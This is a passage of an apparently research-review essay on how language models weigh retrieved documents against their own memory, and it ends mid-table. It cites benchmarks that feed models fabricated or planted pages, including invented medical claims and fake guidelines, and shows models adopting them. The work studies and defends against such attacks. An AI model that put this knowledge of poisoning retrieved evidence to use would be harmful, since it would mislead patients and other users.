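With r at 0.8 and a starting confidence of 0.90 in "yes", one contrary page has the following effect.

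| Share of planted pages | Confidence in "yes" after one page for "no" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.90 |

So on a topic full of planted pages, a reader who barely changes their beliefs is updating correctly. The argument from manipulation counts against rules that treat every contradiction alike, and it gives a reason to discount pages whose authors had a motive to write them whether or not they were true. It does not justify ignoring contrary pages on topics where nobody has such a motive. A model also seldom knows s.

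### From swapped names to fluent falsehoods

Early work on context-memory conflict started from the opposite worry, that models would ignore their documents. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, altered passages by the same kind of substitution that Chen and colleagues used a year later. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They then kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and computed

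memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Longpre and colleagues considered a high ratio bad. They wanted the model to answer "Taiwan", because a system that repeats what it memorised cannot keep up with changing facts. A model trained on questions that people had typed into Google returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models did so more often.

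Longpre and colleagues also found that, on questions from its own training set, the first model was less confident with the altered passage than with the original in 74% of cases. A confidence threshold could therefore have caught many of the conflicts, but they were not satisfied with this solution because abstaining "simply exchanges incorrect answers for no answers".

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that false evidence made by swapping names was too easy for models to resist. A swap can produce a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." after reading it. So they had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting the contrary answer. When GPT-4 was given two such passages and nothing else, it kept its original answer in only 8.9% of the cases where it chose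 a side. When it was given one passage for each side, it kept its answer in 65.4%, and adding a second contrary passage lowered that to 50.3%. The order of the passages also affected the answers of most of the models.

Xie and colleagues call the preference for the side that matches the model's memory "confirmation bias". Whether this preference is a fault depends on how often the memory is right, which the memorisation ratio does not measure. The experiment does show that a model's resistance to clumsy edits is poor evidence that it will resist fluent text, which most later tests of misinformation use.

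### Misleading evidence in medicine

In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Amirshahi (2026) asks whether models reason about evidence or simply adopt its position. The first of the thesis's two studies tests six models, using a design for which Amirshahi and colleagues had already published detailed figures. Its questions, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on other health topics, come from the TREC Health Misinformation track, as do those in HealthContradict. Each model answered first with no document and then with a single document, which was a page assessors had judged helpful, a page they had judged harmful, or one of six kinds of machine-written misinformation. The table gives the percentage of right answers on the 27 non-COVID questions, asked in neutral wording. "Fabricated" refers to the most damaging kind of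 misinformation, which a language model wrote from scratch to support the wrong answer.

| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Fabricated page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 37.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 98.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 97.4 | 36.0 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 | 93.9 | 38.3 | 0.4 |

The first column is imprecise because it covers so few questions (88.9% is 24 out of 27), but sampling error could not explain a fall to 4.4%. The models did better on COVID-19 questions, where GPT-5 answered 80.2% correctly with a harmful page and 31.1% with a fabricated one. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models harder against pandemic misinformation. If so, a model's resistance to misinformation on one topic is weak evidence that it will resist it on another.

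The thesis concludes that even a single helpful document in an otherwise adversarial set makes models substantially more robust. The published figures support this for pairs of documents. When the user's wording already leaned towards the truth, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time with a fabricated page alone and about 40% of the time when a helpful page was added, in either order. The figures support the conclusion much less for larger sets. With eight fabricated passages followed by two helpful ones, GPT-4.1 answered 4.35% of the general questions correctly.

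In the second study, five models judged the truth of scientific claims about COVID-19 and a collection of rumours from journalism. Amirshahi found that the models often reversed their verdicts when the evidence switched between supporting and contradicting a claim, and that the order of the documents also affected their verdicts. A reversal is hard to interpret on its own, because if a fact-checker's job is to report what the documents support, the verdict ought to change when the documents do.

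Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) avoid that ambiguity in *MedMisBench* by asking for the medically correct answer throughout. They collected 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five medical datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash write a sentence supporting each option, true for the correct option and false for the rest. Each model answered the plain question, then answered it again with one of the false sentences added. The main measure is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, which is the rate at which models violate the first invariance.

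Across 11 configurations of seven models, most of them from early 2026, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models lost 51.5% of the answers they had first got right, usually by switching to the option that the false sentence supported. Medical knowledge did not prevent these losses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, had the best score on the plain questions (83.5%) but lost 65.0% of its right answers, while GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning scored 81.3% and lost 36.1%. Longer reasoning reduced the losses for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but increased them for both Gemini models.

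The apparent source of the sentence made a large difference. Models lost 18.5% of their right answers when the false claim came from a patient, 65.2% when it had no stated source, and 69.5% when it came from a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital procedure. This pattern is partly reasonable, since a real guideline does deserve more weight than a patient's guess. But someone inventing a claim can also invent a guideline to support it, so trusting official-looking text gives only limited protection.

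Some of the changes from right to wrong answers may have been defensible, but too few to account for the loss of half the right answers. Zhou and colleagues asked clinicians, medical students and clinical researchers to check a sample of the questions, and the correct answer clearly remained correct after the addition in 84.3% of them. The reviewers also rated 89 responses for harm, and judged 34 to be wrong, influenced by the false claim and potentially seriously harmful. However, 75 of the 89 were wrong, a much higher proportion than in the benchmark as a whole, so this figure does not measure the risk in an ordinary answer.

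### Why benchmarks disagree about the right answer

A model that did perfectly on MedMisBench could fail badly on another well-known test, *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), which measures whether answers agree with the context. About 1,000 of its 4,900 questions are "counterfactual". In one, the question is why a tree branch floats on water, the context is a long invented passage about the magnetic properties of wood, and the answer counted as correct is "Wood is magnetic". GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these school science questions correctly without any context. With the invented passages, it gave the expected false answer 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues describe this as a significant gap in faithfulness, but a tester looking for resistance to misinformation would want the figure to be 0%.

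Other evaluations have adopted this way of scoring. *Context-DPO* (2024) trains models to follow the context and counts the true answer against them when the context contradicts it. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, includes FaithEval and counts strict adherence to the counterfactual passage as a success. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for invented content, holds that answers should agree with the given context even if they are inaccurate.

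The instructions explain much of the difference. Ming and colleagues tell the model to use "only the information provided in the context", and this ability is useful. A customer asking about a shop's returns policy needs the policy in the document, even if the model remembers an older one. Lawyers and novelists also need answers from texts that may be false. But a patient asking what to do about a melanoma needs the truth. Fadeeva and colleagues separate these two properties, faithfulness to the context and factual accuracy, and a capable model could score well on both kinds of test by following the instructions in each.

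A low score is ambiguous when the instruction and the scoring disagree, as they do when HealthContradict supplies only the incorrect page. It could mean that the model accepts false evidence too readily or that it is following the instruction.

FaithEval also has about 1,500 questions with inconsistent contexts, where one passage is genuine and a language model has altered another to support a different answer. For example, the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in the genuine passage and William Shakespeare in the altered one. The expected response is "conflict". This describes the two passages faithfully, but it is also what someone trying to suppress the tiger's name would want. A model that replied "Richard Parker, although one passage gives a different name" would serve the reader better than one that only reported a conflict.

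The remaining questions have contexts that lack the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, uses the inconsistent and unanswerable questions but leaves out the counterfactual ones, so its version of FaithEval never rewards a model for repeating a falsehood. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) is stricter about models relying on memory. It holds that models should abstain when the context is insufficient, and treats a correct answer then as a possible sign that the model used what it already knew.

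### When the model's memory is wrong

An obvious objection is that a model that never changes its answer in response to documents also keeps its wrong answers, and its memory is often wrong. On the PopQA questions that Xie and colleagues used, many of them about obscure people and works, GPT-4 answered incorrectly 48.7% of the time without documents. Even on common health questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 97.4% when it read a helpful page, a gain it would have missed if documents had no effect on its answers.

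Defenders of the robustness view can reply that the first invariance applies only if the original answer is right and the added text is misleading, so it does not require a model to keep a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues' measure counts only questions that the model first answered correctly, so using the added text to correct an earlier error does not lower a model's score.

The reply works for the definition, but it leaves a gap in the test. A model that ignored every document would lose none of its right answers and so get a perfect score. The tester knows which answers are right and which pages are false, whereas the model has to work this out from the same text that may be misleading it. Measuring both directions closes the gap:

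resistance = right answers kept after a false page / right answers before it

correction = wrong answers put right by a true page / wrong answers before it

A model must be able to tell the two kinds of page apart to score well on both resistance and correction rate. A model that never changes its answer has a resistance of 1 and a correction rate of 0. On yes/no questions, a model that believes whatever it reads has a resistance of 0 and a correction rate of 1.

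How much each rate matters depends on what the search program finds. If a share t of the pages are helpful and the rest harmful, a model that reads one page does better than it would from memory when

t > (accuracy with no document − accuracy with a harmful page) / (accuracy with a helpful page − accuracy with a harmful page)

The figures from Amirshahi and colleagues give a threshold of 56% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 85% for GPT-4.1, which has a better memory and so more correct answers to lose. These thresholds are rough because the figures come from only 27 questions, but they show why the objection weakens as models improve. A model with a poor memory gains from following even a mediocre search engine, but one with a good memory can end up worse off unless nearly everything it reads is sound.

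Some evidence suggests that models can be open to correction without being easily misled by false text. When Zhou and colleagues supplied the true sentence along with all the false ones, average accuracy returned to 70.5%. On one set of difficult questions, it rose to 56.3%, from 48.7% without any added text. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning lost only 4.2% of its right answers under these conditions, although the average across all configurations was 18.7%. Warning the model that the added text might be false helped less, reducing the losses from a single false sentence by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models that received the warning.

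Letting the model look for evidence itself had a larger effect. On a set of very hard questions, a single false sentence made Gemini 3.1 Pro lose 81.5% of its right answers, but only 16.1% when it could search the web and check its sources. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 40.7% with the same tools.

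## The case for asking first why the sources disagree

The two cholesterol pages may disagree because they are about different blood fats, since one describes HDL and triglycerides and the other may be referring to LDL. In that case, a good answer combines them. If one page is outdated or wrong, a good answer relies on the other. If researchers are still divided, it presents both sides.

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that no single response suits every conflict. Earlier researchers mostly studied one kind of conflict and designed a response for it, which works only if a system knows in advance which kind it will face. Cattan and colleagues sort search results into five types, each with its own expected response.

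| Type | Question | Search results | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | 10 April 1912; April 1912 | Answer directly, without expressing doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes can make the bus faster; driving is twice as fast in the US | Combine the answers without presenting a debate |
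| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Small studies found benefits; another page advises diabetics against it | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 35; 37; 38 | Give the latest figure, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | 4 April 2017; 30 May 2017 | Give the correct date and ignore the other |

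Unlike conflicting opinions, complementary answers are ones that a person could reasonably accept together. For example, buses can be faster in one city and cars in another. Some conflicts disappear on closer reading. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the extracts on Google's results page gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates were for different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a first car.

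The responses that Cattan and colleagues expect from models suggest when confidence should fall, although they did not measure confidence itself. If a model recognises that a page is outdated or false, it has little reason to doubt the right answer, as the robustness view holds. If good studies disagree, the model should not be very confident in either side, which fits the uncertainty view. Neither view fits complementary information, where several answers are right at once. Chen and colleagues trained a calibrator to abstain whenever passages gave different answers, so it would needlessly abstain on such questions.

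A simpler alternative is to tell users about every conflict. *Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) recommends doing this with citations so that users can decide for themselves. Its dataset, WhoQA, has 5,152 questions about people and things that share a name. One asks for George Washington's occupation, and the Wikipedia passages describe a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. None of the passages is false, and a response must include all the answers to count as right. GPT-3.5 was right 97.9% of the time when it read one passage at a time, but only 36.0% when it read them together. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell much less, from 97.8% to 83.8%, because it tended to list every answer it found.

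A system that reports every answer its sources give does not have to know why they disagree. This works well for George Washington but less well for the television series, where a wrong date is of no use to the reader even with a citation.

### What a model gains from knowing the type

To test their idea, Cattan and colleagues built CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 queries. They took the queries from existing collections of fast-changing facts, underspecified questions, contested yes/no questions and unambiguous questions. Each query has an average of 9.2 Google results, trimmed to the most relevant part of each page. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently and then discussed their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result. The annotators could choose "other" as a label but never did.

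Models often misidentified the type of conflict. The best of the five that Cattan and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right for 65.3% of queries, and the worst for 53.1%. Always answering "no conflict" would have been right for 35%.

They also had models answer the queries either without any information about the type, with their own guess at it, or with the correct type. Another language model judged whether each response was appropriate, and agreed with human judgments on 89% of a sample of 100. On average, the correct type raised the share of appropriate responses by 24 percentage points, and a guessed type raised it by 9. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before answering.

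| Type | Queries | No type given | Guessed type | Correct type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 115 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

The best evidence for identifying the type of conflict first is that the model made opposite mistakes on different types. On contested questions, its inappropriate responses gave only one view or leaned heavily towards one. On questions with no conflict or with outdated sources, it often hedged although there was no real dispute. One response about visitors to the International Space Station treated a 2022 figure of 258 and "over 260" from other sources as a disagreement, when a newer page gave 279. Training a model to express more doubt would therefore improve its answers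 to contested questions but make its answers to the others worse.

Providing the conflict type mostly improves how the model presents its answer. For the 228 queries with a single right answer, 90.8% of this model's responses included that answer without the type and 89.9% with it. The type also indicates much of what the judge will look for, so some improvement was to be expected.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the experiment on 406 of the queries, using Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. They found 87.9% of responses appropriate with no type given, 91.6% with a guessed type and 95.3% with the correct one. On contested questions, 82.4% were appropriate with no type given, compared with the 36.2% that Cattan and colleagues reported for the thinking version. Khatri and colleagues note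 that their judge was more lenient. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the correct type still helped, but guessed types did not (89.7%, against 91.1% with no type).

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, found an even smaller effect. They trained four open models to assess each document, name the type of conflict, and then answer or refuse for lack of evidence. Supplying the correct type raised these models' score for appropriate behaviour by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. In models without this training, it lowered most scores, including the share of claims that the documents supported. The models were small, and the automated judges agreed only moderately with people about appropriate behaviour (a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the result shows that not every system will gain 24 points.

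The training had a much larger effect on refusals. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both needless and missed refusals, untrained models scored at most 0.429 and trained models at least 0.826. The five types do not cover cases where a model should refuse, because Cattan and colleagues removed the 18 queries for which Google found nothing relevant.

### How often each kind occurs

Whether guessing the type of conflict helps depends on the mix of questions a system receives. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, guessing raised the score by 37.1 points on contested questions, lowered it by 3.7 points on questions without conflict, and made little difference elsewhere. At those rates, guessing raises the overall score only if there is more than one contested question for every ten without conflict. CONFLICTS has about seven for every ten. The threshold is rough because the 3.7-point drop amounts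 to about six responses, but a system that mostly answers uncontroversial questions could do worse if it guesses the type.

CONFLICTS cannot show how common each type is because, as Cattan and colleagues warn, the mix reflects the queries they chose, which came from collections known to produce conflicts. They count 65% of the queries as having some kind of conflict, including those whose answers were complementary. Only 182 queries, or 40%, had answers that could not all be true, and five of those involved misinformation. They suggest that misinformation is rare among the top ten results because search engines demote unreliable pages. Some false claims may also be among the 115 contested queries, since annotators who see a false claim on a disputed topic could reasonably label it an opinion.

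Other datasets give different figures. In ConfRAG, another dataset for retrieval-augmented generation, 57.2% of 1,814 questions had explicit contradictions. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, put the figure at up to 25% for unambiguous questions. That restriction excludes most cases where an unclear question has several right answers.

Neither the five cases of misinformation nor ConfRAG's 57.2% shows how often ordinary users meet conflicting sources. Measuring that would take a random sample of real searches, each labelled by type of conflict. The 57.2% also doesn't show why the sources contradicted each other. Misinformation could be much more common on health topics, or in a company's own files, which no search engine has filtered. Mishra and colleagues had to compile a separate set of 100 questions for types of conflict that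 web searches did not reliably find, such as facts that have since changed.

### Several conflicts at once

CONFLICTS gives each query one label, but one set of search results can contain several kinds of conflict. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces the RAMDocs dataset to test such cases. Suppose a user asks when Michael Jordan was born. One page gives 1963 for the basketball player and another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, so both years belong in the answer. A third page gives 1998 for the basketball player, which is false, and a fourth is irrelevant.

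RAMDocs has 500 such questions, with an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each. One to three documents support each valid answer, so one answer can have more support than another without being more correct. Wang and colleagues also added up to two documents in which they replaced the right answer with a false one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. A response passes only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

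Their own method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. An aggregator, which is another call to the model, compares the answers, decides which are compatible, and writes a summary with an explanation. The copies read the summary and can change their answers. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if no answer changes. Because each copy reads only one document, several pages about the basketball player cannot crowd out the only page about the professor. The table gives the percentage of RAMDocs questions that each model passed.

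| Model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

The debate improved every model's score, but by at most 5.8 points, and it can take about 20 model calls per question when there are five or six documents. All three models are well behind today's best, so their low scores are weak evidence about current systems. The changes in score as the evidence varied are more informative. In one test, each question had two right answers, each supported by one document, and Wang and colleagues added up to three documents supporting the same false answer. The score for a single prompt fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG did better but also declined. When three documents support the false answer and only one supports each right answer, rejecting the false answer requires some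 basis other than the number of documents.

Researchers do not always agree on the right response, even to the same passages. For the FaithEval questions with inconsistent contexts, Ming and colleagues expect the reply "conflict". Wang and colleagues used the same questions but require a response to give the right answer and leave out the false one. A model that always reported the conflict would pass the first test and fail the second.

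Researchers also disagree on the list of types. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* presents ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 examples with six types of conflict. Three types have a single right answer: misinformation, temporal conflicts (where the answer changed over time) and inferential conflicts (where a chain of reasoning contains a mistake). The other three call for a balanced summary: ambiguity, differences of perspective, and differences of granularity, where one answer is more specific than another. Cattan and colleagues do not count small differences of granularity, such as "April 1912" and "10 April 1912", as conflicts, and want a direct answer. For granularity conflicts in ContextConflict, a model should instead combine the levels of detail and explain that they are compatible.

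Accuracy on the types with one right answer varied a good deal.

| Model | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44.3% | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 38.6% | 65.7% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on inferential and temporal conflicts but 23 points apart on misinformation, so a single overall score for handling conflict would hide this difference. The temporal questions may also be easier than real ones, since the dataset's evidence includes explicit dates added to make the order of events clear.

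A model can also choose the right kind of response but carry it out badly. On the ambiguity questions, the summary should have included every passage, but the first passage accounted for 69% of the measured influence on the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

### Inferring the type from the disputed evidence

Some of ContextConflict's examples come from medical cases in which two lines of reasoning reach different diagnoses. An example is a granularity conflict if clinicians marked both diagnoses correct but one is more specific, and an inferential conflict if they marked only one correct. Assigning the type therefore required the clinicians' judgments. A system answering a real question has no such judgments and must work out the type from the conflicting documents.

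This weakness affects some types more than others. A system can see that a question about Michael Jordan could refer to two people without knowing when either was born. But it must decide that a page is wrong before labeling it misinformation, so the label cannot help with that decision. Consistent with this, Cattan and colleagues found that giving the model the correct type raised appropriate responses by 52 points for contested questions, but by only 6 points for outdated information and misinformation, where the model still has to work out which source to trust.

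Newer models have improved only modestly at naming the type. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right for 70.0% of queries at its lowest thinking level, and more thinking reduced this to 66.7%. When they ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 458 queries, it scored 60.7%, below the published 65.3%. People do better. Mishra and colleagues' reviewers agreed on the type for 95% of their benchmark examples and 83% of their training examples, so the documents usually contain enough for people to reach the same judgment, though that judgment can still be wrong.

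CONFLICTS contains very little misinformation, so Khatri and colleagues created more by taking 96 queries without conflict and rewriting one search result for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets as misinformation, compared with 3.1% of the originals. It still labelled 28.1% of the altered sets "no conflict". That label is harmless if the model then answers correctly, but the model may not have noticed the false page. The test was fairly easy because the other results did not conflict and the questions were factual. A false claim about a disputed treatment, repeated on several pages, would be harder to tell from a real difference of opinion.

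Khatri and colleagues also found that removing every date made no significant difference to the labels' accuracy, although they had expected publication dates to help models recognise outdated pages. They think models rely instead on wording such as "former" or "as of". The order of the results did affect the labels. Shuffling the results changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's label for 9.4% of queries, while repeating the same request changed it for 3.4%. Among 11 decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text, shuffling changed between 5.4% and 42.1% of labels. The reason two pages disagree cannot depend on which of them comes first, so some of these labels must be wrong.

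Models seem to register that a conflict exists. ContextConflict trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and for most types of conflict these separated conflicting from consistent evidence with an AUROC above 0.85. But each comparison covered only one type, so the result shows that the activations carry information about whether there is a conflict, not whether they distinguish one cause from another.

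A system that is unsure of the type can keep several explanations in play instead of committing to one. Its confidence in an answer is then an average over the possible types, weighted by how likely each is:

P(right) = Σ P(type) × P(right, if that type)

As an invented example, suppose that a model answers "yes" to the cholesterol question. The answer has a 0.90 probability of being right if the contrary page is misinformation, and 0.60 if researchers are divided. If the two explanations are equally likely, the model's confidence should be 0.75. A system that considered only one explanation would report 0.90 or 0.60. Asking why the sources disagree therefore changes how far the model should lower its confidence, but doesn't remove the need to lower it. The reduction should be small only when the model has good grounds for thinking that the contrary page is wrong.

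This would work only if the probabilities of the types were trustworthy. The decision models' probabilities were moderately trustworthy. Their expected calibration error ranged from 0.03 to 0.19, and their confidence separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.76. The models were also better at detecting planted falsehoods than their labels suggested. Most of them seldom chose "misinformation" as the most likely type, but they usually gave it a higher probability when a false page was present.

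When a model is unsure why its sources disagree, choosing a response is harder than averaging probabilities, because some of the possible reasons call for incompatible responses. If a page might be either outdated or one side of a dispute, the model can give the newest answer and mention the older one. That response is acceptable if the page is outdated and at least partly right if there is a dispute. If the page might be either misinformation or one side of a research dispute, no similar compromise exists, because the model should leave out misinformation but present both sides of a research dispute neutrally.

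The cholesterol pages pose this problem. HealthContradict treats the second page as wrong, but someone who read only the two passages could reasonably conclude that researchers disagree. The 148 trials that Smart and colleagues pooled are strong evidence against that conclusion, but neither passage mentions them. To choose between the two responses, a system needs information about the sources that the passages don't contain, including how often each source has been right.

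## The case for weighing sources by their reliability

Two systems could reasonably respond differently to the same pair of cholesterol pages. If one system's search program finds a correct page nine times out of ten and the other's only one time in four, the first system has more reason to believe a page that contradicts its memory. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) argue that to settle such a disagreement, a model needs a prior, which is an estimate of how often the context is right where the system is in use, as well as separate evidence about the context and about the model's own knowledge. The methods they reviewed instead apply a rule chosen in advance, such as following the documents or trusting memory.

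Their argument starts from a scoring rule. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining 0. If an answer has probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. A system should then give its most probable answer only when that answer's probability exceeds L/(1 + L), and abstain otherwise. The threshold is 1/2 if a wrong answer loses 1 point, and 0.80 for a medical system that deducts 4. The system needs calibrated probabilities to apply this rule, since the threshold can't be located from a ranking of answers from safest to riskiest.

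### Why no fixed rule is always best

Let π be the share of contexts that give the right answer, leaving aside those that give none. A rule that ignores π has one average score on right contexts and another on wrong ones, and its overall score is

score = π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts)

A rule's expected score is a straight line when plotted against π, the share of contexts that are right. For example, a rule of following the documents might score +70 on right contexts and −70 on wrong ones, where the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When 90% of contexts are right, it scores 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 70 = 56. When half are right, it scores 0, and when fewer than half are right, it does worse than a system that always abstains. A more cautious rule might score +40 on right contexts and −8 on wrong ones.

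| Share of right contexts | Follow the documents | Cautious rule | Always abstain | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −56 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −35 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 50% | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 75% | 35 | 28 | 0 | 35 |
| 90% | 56 | 35 | 0 | 56 |

Abstaining is best when fewer than 17% of contexts are right, the cautious rule is best between 17% and 67%, and following the documents is best above that. The best available score at each π is the highest of the three straight lines, so it forms a convex curve, which gets steeper as π rises. The same holds for any number of rules whose scores are straight lines. A developer who knows π can choose the best rule for it, matching any fixed rule where that rule is best and beating it everywhere else.

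The proof assumes that settings differ only in their share of right contexts, while right contexts look the same in every setting and so do wrong ones. That is a strong assumption, because a collection of satirical pages and a collection of forged medical guidelines could have the same π, but a model would probably resist the satire more easily. The proof also doesn't establish how much a developer gains by knowing π.

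### Why disagreement has no direction

A developer who does not know π might let the size of the disagreement decide how far to trust the documents. AdaCAD, a method from 2025, works this way. It runs the model with and without the documents and combines the two scores for each possible next token:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with documents − α × score without documents

A larger α pushes the answer further towards the documents and away from memory. AdaCAD sets α to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of token probabilities, p and q, which measures how far each lies from their average, m:

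JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

It is 0 if p and q are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they do not overlap. Swapping p and q leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 from memory, and the second cholesterol page reduces this to 0.10. The divergence is 0.37, and AdaCAD raises the probability of the false answer "no" from 0.90 to 0.98. If the model's memory had instead favoured "no" at 0.90 and a correct page had moved it to "yes" at 0.90, the divergence would be the same, and AdaCAD would raise the probability of the true answer to 0.98.

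Bayes' theorem shows what is missing. When the two sources disagree,

log odds that the context is right and memory wrong = log odds from the prior + log likelihood ratio of the evidence

A measurement contributes to the last term only if its values tend to differ between cases where the context is right and cases where memory is right. Symmetry makes the divergence a poor candidate, but whether it helps is an empirical question. If false pages usually changed the model's probabilities more than true ones did, for instance, a large divergence would be a reason to trust memory.

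### The GRACE benchmark

To answer it, Pham and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes only the context. The contexts come from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, which stores facts as links such as "John Steinbeck – award received – Nobel Prize in Literature". Each question has four context states:

- clean, with the facts that lead to the right answer intact
- broken, with one of those facts missing
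- wrong branch, with false facts in their place
- competing, with both the true facts and the false ones

The model's answer without context is the same in all four states, so differences in score come from the context alone. Most of the tests used 675 questions, or 2,700 question-context pairs. Without context, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 43.4% of questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly, so its memory was also too unreliable to trust automatically.

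Pham and Tran ran AdaCAD with Llama 3.1 8B. On wrong-branch contexts, α, AdaCAD's measure of divergence, averaged 0.375 when the model knew the answer and 0.367 when it did not, a difference well within sampling error. α was 0.069 higher with false facts than on the clean version of the same question. It could therefore be used to weakly detect a conflict, but not to tell which side to believe.

For 267 questions, Llama could answer correctly from memory but the context was wrong. With an ordinary prompt that allowed it to use both sources, Llama mostly abstained and was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% with AdaCAD. AdaCAD also had the highest score of any method on clean contexts, as one would expect if its push is equally strong in both directions.

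The measurement covers only the first token of the answer, and only the roughly half of cases where the output began with a name. Averaged over all tokens, α was slightly lower when the model knew the answer (0.154 versus 0.171), which is the helpful direction. The argument also leaves out measures that treat the two sources differently, such as the model's uncertainty with and without the documents.

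### A system with an adjustable prior

Pham and Tran then built a system that has both missing inputs. Before answering, the model writes short notes on its own knowledge about the question and the facts in the context. It does this six times to identify which notes recur. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true. The model then reads the context and the notes together and reports the context's claims, its own knowledge, and its conclusion separately.

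Finally, a trained classifier called the selector gives each candidate answer a probability and shifts those that came from the context:

new log odds = old log odds + log odds of π − log odds of 0.25

The last term is there because a quarter of the contexts in its training data were clean. Suppose the selector gives an answer from the context a probability of 0.40. If the operator sets π to 0.50, the odds triple from 0.67 to 2 and the probability rises to 0.67, so the system gives an answer it would otherwise have withheld.

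Across the four states, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen. The best existing method, universal self-consistency, samples several answers and has the model choose the most consistent one. It scored 29.4. With Llama, the system scored 35.0 and the best alternative, the ordinary prompt, scored 27.5. The table gives the scores with Qwen, including those of Astute RAG, which relies mainly on the model's memory.

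| Context state | Ordinary prompt | Self-consistency | Astute RAG | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.5 | 71.6 | 40.1 | 64.3 |
| Broken | 37.3 | 45.9 | 24.6 | 44.1 |
| Wrong branch | −63.9 | −56.9 | −8.4 | 17.9 |
| Competing | 46.5 | 57.2 | 30.4 | 55.0 |
| All | 22.6 | 29.4 | 21.7 | 45.3 |

The ordinary prompt's results are close to the invented rule's +70 and −70. The full system loses a few points on clean contexts and gains about 80 on wrong ones.

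Pham and Tran also mixed clean and wrong-branch contexts in different proportions and set π to the true share each time. The system matched or beat the best existing method at every mixture. But their scores show what would have happened if the operator had left π at 0.25 throughout. The rounded figures below are for Qwen.

| Share of right contexts | Best existing method | System with the true π | System with π left at 0.25 |
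|---|---|---|---|
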